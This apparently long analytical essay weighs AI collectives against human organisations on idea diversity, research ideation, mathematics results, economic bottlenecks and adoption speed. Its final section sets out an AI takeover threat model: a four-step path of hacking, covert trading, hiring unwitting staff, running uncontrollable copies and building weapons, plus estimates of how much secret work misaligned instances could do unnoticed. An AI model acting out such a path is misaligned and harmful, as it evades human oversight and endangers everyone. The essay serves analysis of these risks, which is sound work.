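The quality of the judges can also change who wins. With perfect judges, a thousand independent people beat copies that average 130, by 165 to 150. With poor judges, the people lose by 132 to 140, because variety helps only if someone can pick out the best idea. The average therefore matters most where good ideas are hard to recognise.

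### How alike are AI models' ideas?

Nobody has measured r for copies of an AI model, but there is evidence on how similar their answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

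Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A company that buys models from several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike because they share a topic. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a similarity above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic does not explain all of the similarity.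 But neither team collected human answers for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known test, in which models write a metaphor about time. Out of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. The rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. This suggests that asking a model for a list is an easy way to get more variety, because the model can take account of what it has already suggested, whereas separate copies can't avoid one another's ideas unless someone shows them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, but they didn't measure the quality of the answers.

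Metaphors are very different from research ideas or business plans. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine AI models. For each paper, they found four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it, gave the models those studies' titles and abstracts, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by type.

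The AI models tended to make the same kind of suggestion whatever the field. Between 47 and 64 per cent of their ideas started from the thought that separate lines of research needed connecting, compared with only 12 per cent of the human ideas. Between 23 and 39 per cent of the AI ideas mainly combined existing methods, compared with 5 per cent of the human ideas.

The set-up probably explains part of this difference. The researchers gave the models a handful of papers and told them to look for gaps across them, which encourages connecting ideas. The human authors had no such instruction, and they could draw on failed experiments, conversations and the equipment in their laboratories. The human ideas also came from thousands of teams. One company's research department, with its own habits and favourite methods, might look narrow by the same measure.

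### Would anyone recognise the best idea?

Robert Miles, whose model the table uses, argues that a company's creativity is limited even if its staff have brilliant ideas, because it will adopt only those that its decision-makers can recognise as good. His example is move 37 of a game that AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A commentator took the move for a mistake. If a junior employee had suggested it to a company playing the same game, the company's Go experts would almost certainly have turned it down.

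AlphaGo could play move 37 because it didn't need anyone's approval, but an AI system that works for a company usually does. If the managers insist on understanding every proposal, they will reject good ones that look as strange as move 37 did, and their judgement will limit how creative the company can be. They could let the system decide by itself, but then the company will also act on its mistakes, which may look just as strange.

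People can accept an idea they don't understand if its source has a good enough record. Go players now study the unusual moves of Go programs because those programs keep winning. A Go program can build a record quickly because each game ends with a clear result. But an AI system that proposes where a car maker should build its next factory might not produce its first result for ten years, and even then nobody would know how the alternatives would have turned out.

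Research ideas are in between, since a few months of work can show whether many of them succeed. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts recognise good ideas in advance. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for research on language software without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

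Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas, assigned at random within the topics the researcher preferred. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each, mostly kept to the original idea, and wrote a short paper. Another group of experts rated the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

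| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI system's ideas were ahead on every measure before anyone had tried them, but behind on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell much more. An organisation that chose projects by reading proposals would have funded the AI's ideas and probably gained nothing by it.

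How the AI ideas were selected may explain part of the fall. If you choose from thousands of proposals by how good they look, you tend to pick ones that look better than they are. The human ideas had not been through selection on that scale. Si and colleagues also found that ratings before and after were only weakly related in most cases, so the experts were poor judges of human ideas too.

The system in this study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how good today's AI ideas are. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts chose between pairs of research proposals by different AI models, and models that did well on one quality, such as novelty, did well on the others too. This suggests that better general reasoning brings better proposals, which is some reason to expect newer models to improve. But these experts also judged ideas that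 nobody had carried out. When two models were closely matched, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53 to 59 per cent of cases, so a model may gain a little just by writing more.

### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematics avoids most of these problems. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. An AI system can therefore try thousands of strange ideas without anyone having to find them plausible. Carrying out an idea also takes only more thinking, because the finished proof is the product.

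*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives the first results of a test of how often AI systems can solve problems that mathematicians care about. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those listed on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website were still open in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Five AI models had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

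Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Every successful attempt on those three cost more than $300, so the larger budgets seem to have helped more than the repetition. Astra solved the first two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, and it made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. Some of that pattern reflects how hard each problem is, but we would also expect it if copies of a model mostly succeed or fail together.

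The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, including all failed attempts, or about $44,000 each. That may well be less than it costs to employ a mathematician for a year, and one mathematician would not normally settle a problem of this kind in that time.

In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from that release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

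Some of these results have been checked more thoroughly than others. In Epoch AI's own test, a program confirms that the proof establishes exactly the statement on the list, and Bloom reviewed the statements that had not come from an existing library. Genewein and colleagues note that many, but not all, of OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean versions. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments themselves.

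A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at the time. Translating a proof into Lean can also be a huge job. One AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

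We also don't know how often the companies' systems fail. In September, Epoch AI complained that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. We can't work out a success rate from the 700 proofs without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried or what it spent.

Nobody has given a team of mathematicians the same 68 problems, budget and deadline, so this isn't a direct comparison with an organisation. But for decades, any mathematics department in the world could have tried to solve them. The departments never worked on them as one organisation, and some problems may have had little attention, though Bloom chose them partly because they looked hard. The system settled several of them in a few days each, which no department has shown it can do.

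Other recent AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list also come from fields where results are easy to test. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, which a computer can time, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, which a programmer can try to exploit. One translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and programmers can test the new version against the old one. The list also includes proposals for using existing drugs against other diseases, but testing those requires experiments on cells and patients, and an AI system has to wait for the results just as people do.

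The evidence favours AI in fields where tests are cheap. The similarity between members of an AI collective is less of a problem there, because the best models' attempts are now good on average and a failed attempt costs a few hundred dollars. An organisation can use the same tests, but it can't make as many attempts, and each of its people takes much longer over one.

### Strategy and taste

In Epoch AI's test, people had already done part of the creative work. Erdős had posed or studied the problems, and Bloom had decided which ones were worth solving. Choosing a good question is a matter of taste, which Lean cannot check. The same is true of deciding which film to make or which market to enter.

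There is much less evidence about AI in such cases, and it is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that AI models have narrower research tastes than scientists do. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each chatbot answer and found that AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. That is a drawback for a film studio, which may do better with a film that some people love than with one that everybody finds acceptable.

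Organisations are not obviously good at this either. Their staff may have more varied ideas, but a few leaders choose among those ideas, and the experts in Si's study were poor at predicting which research would succeed. If human judges are this weak, the earlier table suggests that an AI system with better ideas on average would win, even though its ideas are less varied. But we don't know whether its strategic ideas are better on average, because the same weak judges would have to assess them.

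Getting the same answer from an AI does more harm when the organisations using it are competing. Ten laboratories that ask the same model for a proof and get the same correct one each still have a proof. But if ten supermarket chains ask it where to open their next shop and all get the same town, most of them will lose money there. A chain whose property manager had a worse but different idea might earn more than any of them.

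## How far does better thinking lead to better results?

A supermarket chain that has found the best town for its next shop still has to buy land, get planning permission, hire builders and persuade people to change where they shop. Most goals similarly take money, materials, experiments, permission, trust and other people's time as well as thought. A system that thinks much better than the chain's managers doesn't automatically have more of any of these. How much it gains depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on whether better thinking reduces the need for everything else.

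### What is faster thinking worth?

Amdahl's law, which explains why a large team can't rush serial work, also gives a first estimate of what faster thinking would achieve. Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and s how many times faster the thinking becomes. If nothing else changes,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a drug company has a ten-year research programme, with six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in about three weeks, but the experiments would still take four years, so the whole programme would be only about 2.5 times faster. If thinking took up 95 per cent of the ten years instead of 60 per cent, the AI system would finish the programme in about seven months, which is about 17 times faster.

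| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When thinking takes 60 per cent of the time, most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Two people could therefore agree about how fast an AI system thinks and still disagree greatly about its results, because they disagree about p, the share of time that thinking takes. This share is hard to measure because scientists often think about the next experiment while the current one is running, and speeding up that thinking saves no time.

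People usually reply that better thinking also shortens the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose the company's four years of experiments are four one-year experiments. If the AI can tell in advance that two would teach the company nothing, the programme takes just over two years, which is almost five times faster than before. If the company can also run the remaining two at the same time, the programme takes just over one year, which is more than nine times faster than before, and making the thinking instant would save only another three weeks.

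Experiments on two unrelated drug candidates can run side by side, but an experiment whose design depends on the result of another has to wait for it. Running experiments side by side also takes more laboratory space, which a rich company run by people can already pay for. The AI's own contribution would be knowing which experiments to skip, and the formula can't be used to estimate how often it would know this.

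### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return of a worker or machine is what one more adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of instances of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and considers what would limit their achievements.

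Factors other than intelligence also limit results. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some data doesn't exist yet. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow many things down, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

Many of these limits are weaker in the long run. An AI system can't make a mouse age faster, but it might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It might also help physicists build a larger accelerator or a government simplify clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI systems back at first, and expects the systems to find more and more ways around them later.

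In biology and medicine, he predicts that such AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. These discoveries are often new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

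Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. This makes sense because millions of AI instances could pursue many discoveries at once, but each line of research requires experiments done one after another, and each takes time.

Clinical trials might become shorter too. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done so in about two.

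He calls his estimates guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. His evidence from past discoveries is also weaker than it looks. A laboratory that makes one major discovery attracts money, equipment and talented students, so its later successes don't reflect skill alone. Hindsight also makes it easy to say that biologists could have seen the importance of CRISPR earlier. Still, his point that better tools can replace slow experiments is a specific reason to expect a greater speedup than Amdahl's law allows.

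### Weak links

Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's idea into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, a laboratory divides its budget among many research tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, including AI systems, can do some. Poor results on one task hold back the whole project, and the parameter θ determines how strongly. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the results on all tasks, which is the kind of average that Amdahl's law uses.

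Jones estimates that machines and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they do now, research would go only 2.25 times faster. Eliminating the third of research time that machine tasks take up would make research 1.5 times faster, and spending the machine budget on people instead would make it another 1.5 times faster. If AI could improve only half of these tasks, because the others depend on things like microscopes and buildings, research would go 1.44 times faster.

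The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. Suppose people keep a share ρ of their current tasks and machines become infinitely good at all the others. Research then goes 1/(2ρ/3)² times faster.

| Share of their current tasks that people keep | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 25% | 36 |
| 10% | 225 |

A human organisation can use the same AI systems as an AI-run one, so the comparison depends on how much work each leaves to people. If a company's rules and habits keep people on half of their current tasks, its research can go at most nine times faster. An AI-run rival that leaves people a tenth of their tasks could go up to 225 times faster on the same budget. These limits assume infinitely good machines, so both would gain less in practice, but the AI-run rival could still have a very large advantage without having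 a better AI.

Jones took the value of −1 from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where it was the estimate for the median field. That study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so the value may be wrong for AI. But Jones has other evidence that weak links matter. His computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

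The model also explains why progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in medicine. Thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, whereas drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments. An AI system that proves theorems much faster than any university might therefore develop drugs only modestly faster than a large company.

However, the list of tasks in the model is fixed. An AI system that replaced an animal experiment with a quick simulation would remove a weak link. Jones and Amodei agree that slow steps limit what intelligence can do. They differ mainly in how many of those steps they expect to remain.

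Another economist, Charles Jones (2026), applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate extremely fast, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. He expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Damage could come sooner, because someone who wants a system to fail may need to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack into a bank.

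Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model of this kind using American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, and in the model an unlimited amount of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. They also estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the benefit of moving a task from people to machines grows over time.

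Predictions from such models depend heavily on when this happens. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper includes estimates that AI will raise output by 4 per cent by 2040 and that explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the economy would be growing by 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

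### How much better could anyone do?

Even a task that consists entirely of thinking may leave little room for improvement. Grace uses the term "headroom" for how much better a task could be done than the best current performance. For example, nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a designer who works twice as fast can't make them twice as useful. Some very complicated tasks also have little headroom. An AI system probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because small measurement errors grow too quickly.

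Grace expects more room for improvement where people's methods are clumsy, as in arithmetic before calculators, or where the time spent thinking slows the work down. Competitive tasks are harder to classify. A brilliant AI prosecutor would win more cases against human lawyers, but if the defence had an equally brilliant AI lawyer, verdicts might be much the same as now. She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall, but considers the question open.

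The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has limited room to improve. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which hardly changes the ball once it is nearly a perfect sphere. He doesn't think individual people have quite reached that point, and he grants that machines have other advantages. His view is a conjecture, and even if it's right, an AI that reasons no better than a very clever person could be much faster and run as many copies at once.

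An organisation may have little room to improve the quality of its service but a lot of room to cut its costs. A postal service that already delivers 97 per cent of its letters on time can raise that figure by at most three percentage points, but an AI system might find a way to deliver the same letters with half as many vans. This would be a large gain in efficiency, although people waiting for letters would hardly notice it.

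### Intelligence is one resource among many

Grace also doubts that more intelligence reliably brings more success. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help, and she knows of no reason a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh a lead in these. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people's, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has little influence on the world.

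These figures are a better measure of power than of results. An employee who invents a valuable medicine may get only an ordinary salary, while the company and patients get most of the benefit. Her pay would then be a fair sign of how much power her intelligence brought her, but would greatly understate what it achieved.

Grace argues that human abilities vary widely, in reply to the further objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much about a superintelligence. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But even the cleverest employee has only one working life, so the earnings figures can't show what would happen if she could work on a thousand projects at once.

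AI systems are harder to trust than people. Grace points out that employers don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. An employer that can't verify this has a reason to prefer people, even if the AI would do the job equally well. Suppose an AI system designs a bridge in an hour, and the city then pays engineers to spend six months checking the design. The city gets its design much sooner than before, but it still has to wait for engineers it trusts to check it.

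### What could slow down AI itself?

All of this assumes somebody has built a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with what might overcome them. They don't claim to know which will be serious. Several would also limit what the finished system could achieve.

| Obstacle | What might overcome it | Would it also limit a finished superintelligence? |
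|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data that AI systems generate themselves | Yes, where data comes from slow experiments |
| Money, energy and materials run short | Income from AI, more efficient computers | Yes, because laboratories and factories need them too |
| Today's neural networks are the wrong approach | New kinds of AI | No |
| Research gets harder as a field matures | More and better AI researchers | Yes, in most sciences |
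| AI systems can't form new concepts by themselves | Learning directly from the physical world, larger AI collectives | Perhaps, in basic science |
| Nobody can test superhuman abilities quickly | Tests that AI systems help to design | Yes, where people must approve its plans |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Competition between companies and countries | Yes, because laws also restrict how people use AI |

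An AI might lack the concepts it needs to make new discoveries, because today's models learn mainly from what people have already worked out. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. It would have to develop many of the necessary concepts from observations of the world and then test them in real experiments, which would limit how fast it could progress.

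AI collectives have a clearer advantage when research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training more researchers takes years. If AI systems could do the same work, an operator might start 20 times as many of them within hours by postponing other computing, or within weeks by installing new computers. This would speed up the thinking but not the experiments.

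### Is AI a normal technology?

People and governments can also delay results by adopting AI slowly. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the effects of AI to spread gradually for this reason. They distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to change the world. Humans gained most of their power through technology, without becoming more intelligent as a species, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI as a tool under their control.

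They divide the spread of a technology into stages, which a review on the legal website Jotwell illustrates with an example from law. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. There can be a long delay at each stage. Narayanan also notes in a set of slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

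Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptical about how much room there is to improve on human performance. In "AI as Normal Technology", they predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple software. If they are right, a good team of human forecasters could match a superintelligence at this task, partly because elections depend on too many accidents for anyone to predict reliably.

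The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group argued that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in medicine, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect caution, and that AI systems could speed up progress by doing AI research themselves. Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepted that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denied that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

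Part of this dispute is about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still transform a society. A post on the EA Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, observes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of a chief executive's decisions. Many people would call such an AI a superhuman manager. Calling AI "normal" doesn't settle whether it would make those decisions well, which anyone comparing it with organisations needs to know.

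They also disagree about facts, including how quickly companies, courts and hospitals will hand over decisions to AI, and whether people could still control a system that makes most of the decisions. Researchers can measure the speed of the handover, but control is much harder to test in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also mean their phrase partly as advice on how people should treat AI, and measuring how fast companies adopt it can't show on its own whether that advice is good.

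In a joint essay later in 2025, members of the two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much more capable general systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They therefore still disagree mainly about when such systems will arrive.

An organisation run by AI wouldn't be delayed by having to persuade its own staff to use AI, but it would still depend on outsiders. An AI law firm could write its argument in a minute, but the court might not hear the case for months.

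### When AI speeds up only part of the work

An organisation run by people may use AI to speed up one step and leave the others as they are. Suppose writing code takes up a third of the time a software company needs for a release, and AI makes the writing four times faster. By Amdahl's law, the company could then bring out only a third more releases a year, because deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing problems would take as long as before. Someone who counted only lines of code would greatly overestimate how much more software people get to use.

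AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but Benjamin Jones points out that it doesn't by itself make the design of new drugs much faster. Similarly, he notes that computers transformed some key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important research.

Amodei takes AlphaFold as a sign of what more general systems could do, because it solved an important problem much more effectively than decades of careful human work had. AlphaFold's success is consistent with his view, but it does one task, while the AI he has in mind would do nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments.

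An organisation run by AI would probably gain more than a human one that uses AI to speed up a single step. When programmers write twice as much code, their colleagues have twice as much to review. With human reviewers the queue gets longer, but an AI collective could start more instances to review the code. It could also arrange the whole business around work that takes minutes, instead of fitting AI into weekly meetings and yearly budgets. Similarly, when factories adopted electricity, many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. They gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

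The advantage would probably be smaller for rare and important decisions. Grace compares people who are good at mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. The first group may do better in a supermarket, where nobody wants to use a calculator for every item, but not when choosing a mortgage, because anyone will take a minute to use a calculator for that. Similarly, a board deciding whether to build a factory can spend a week consulting an AI system. An AI-run company might decide in an hour, but it would save only a week on a project that takes years.

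A software company run by AI might remove much of the delay between writing code and releasing it, but it would have less control over how many people downloaded its products. People who already have a budgeting app they like may have no reason to try another, however quickly the company produced it.

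## Could one AI system prevail against states and the rest of humanity?

People can limit the success of a new budgeting app just by ignoring it, but a government that discovered an AI system hiding money or building weapons would deliberately try to stop it. To prevail, the system would have to keep its computers, money and allies while armed opponents tried to take them away.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to gain complete control over the world. That is much harder than winning a market or even a war. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it didn't gain control of the world, either because its lead was too small or because its leaders chose not to try.

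An AI system might also choose not to try to take control of the world. Grace points out that control would help with almost any goal, but is so hard to get that people with ordinary goals never consider it. Taking control may be easier for an AI, though nobody knows how much easier.

### From better thinking to control

Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers", skills at which an AI might become vastly better than people. The table shows what an AI could gain from each and what might prevent it.

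| Skill | What the AI might gain | What might stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI systems | A lead over other AI systems | Too few chips, slow experiments |
| Strategic planning | Plans that opponents don't foresee | Accidents, missing information |
| Persuasion | Human allies, secrets, votes | Distrust, rivals who also persuade |
| Hacking | Money, data, computing power | Defenders with AI of their own |
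| Technology research | New weapons, cheaper production | Time to test and build things |
| Earning money | Chips, buildings, staff | Frozen accounts, owners who keep the income |

The argument that an AI could take over has four steps. An AI first becomes much better than people at some of these skills. It then uses them to get money, technology, human allies or access to other people's computers. It uses these resources to run more copies of itself in places where nobody can switch them off. Finally, it reaches a position that others can't undo, perhaps because it controls most of the world's weapons or could do terrible damage to anyone who attacked it.

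For example, an AI that hacks well might steal computing time and use it to trade shares. With the profits, it could hire people who believe they work for an ordinary company, and have them rent a warehouse and fill it with chips. Copies of the AI running there could design a weapon and order its parts from several factories. Until the last stage, most of this would look like normal business.

The plan fails if any of its four steps fails. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 41 per cent chance. However, the AI might get several attempts at a step. If it lost money on shares, for example, it could try theft or seek a rich ally instead. How many attempts it gets depends on whether the first failure alerts anyone.

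### How large would the AI's side be?

An AI system could have as many instances on its side as its computers can run. A rough estimate is

instances = C / (2 × N × t),

where C is the number of operations per second that the computers can usefully do, N is the model's number of active parameters, and t is the number of tokens each instance produces per second. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for any one token. The formula includes a 2 because each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token.

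Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and can use 30 per cent of that capacity. C is then 6 × 10^19. If the model has 10^12 active parameters and each instance produces 10 tokens per second, roughly three times as fast as a person speaks, the developer can run 3 million instances.

The real number would probably be lower because of memory. Each instance keeps a growing record of what it has read and written. With 3 million instances on 200,000 chips, each chip serves 15 instances. If a chip has 150 gigabytes of memory, each instance can have at most 10 gigabytes, even before leaving room for the model. If long documents raised the need to 50 gigabytes per instance, the chips could hold only 600,000 instances. The chips would also have to reread these records for every new token, so they would spend more time loading data and might use much less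 than 30 per cent of their computing capacity.

Three million instances would still outnumber the staff of Walmart, which employs about 2.1 million people. Because instances can run continuously, they would work as many hours as nearly 13 million people with 40-hour weeks. But that is less than a tenth of the American workforce, and about 0.25 per cent of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. If each instance did no more in an hour than a person does, the AI would be much more like a very large company than a rival to humanity. To match the whole American workforce, each instance would have to do about 13 times as much per hour as a person.

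Holden Karnofsky arrived at a far larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run some 300 million copies for a year, over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

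Each of Karnofsky's copies needs five times as much computing power as an instance in the first estimate, but his developer has about 500 times as much computing power. Doing 10^30 operations in a year would take over 100 million of the chips described above. He was imagining a developer in about 2036, so the estimates differ mostly because his allows for another decade or so of growth in computing.

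Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, suggests that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of their AI systems by 2030. This estimate assumes that AI systems will by then do as much with each operation as a human brain does, and nobody knows whether they will.

Most of these instances would be busy with their owners' work. Grace argues that the outcome depends on how much cognitive labour AI systems do in total, and on how much of it they use to gain power for themselves. Suppose a tenth of the 3 million instances had aims of their own, and each could spend a tenth of its time on them without anyone noticing. Together they would do as much secret work as 30,000 instances working on it full time. That might be enough for a serious hacking campaign, but large states employ far more people than that in their defence.

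### The rest of the world as opponent

Comparing an AI with one company or one army leaves out most of its opponents. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in an argument with Yudkowsky that began on their shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a later in-person debate. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build an AI that improved itself until it could take over the world. Hanson replied that the AI would have to outcompete everyone else in the world combined while it grew.

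Hanson compared this with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three occasions when he thinks growth suddenly became much faster. The first movers' share of the gains shrank from one occasion to the next. Early humans displaced all their closest relatives. When farming spread, perhaps half of the gain went to the first farmers' descendants and half to neighbours who copied them or married into their families. Edinburgh was an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world, because other places copied its methods and it needed their goods.

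Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but Hanson also gave reasons to expect one. Most useful technologies combine thousands of small improvements by different people. Ideas leak, and producers need one another's products. A team that keeps its inventions secret also loses most of the help it could get from others.

His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each new tool to build better ones, much as an AI might improve itself. He understood where computers were going long before almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and other people turned his ideas into the products we use.

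An AI's opponents would also have AI. A bank that feared an AI hacker could use a similar system to find the holes in its own software first. Grace expects an independent AI to keep some advantages over people with AI tools, particularly when a situation changes quickly. It would also know the purpose of the whole plan while working on each part, which a tool often doesn't. These advantages could matter much more in a ten-minute cyberattack than in a five-year race to build better missiles.

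Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later developed Hanson's argument. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. If he is right, many companies and governments will have had powerful AI for years before any system could improve at the speed Yudkowsky feared. But Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

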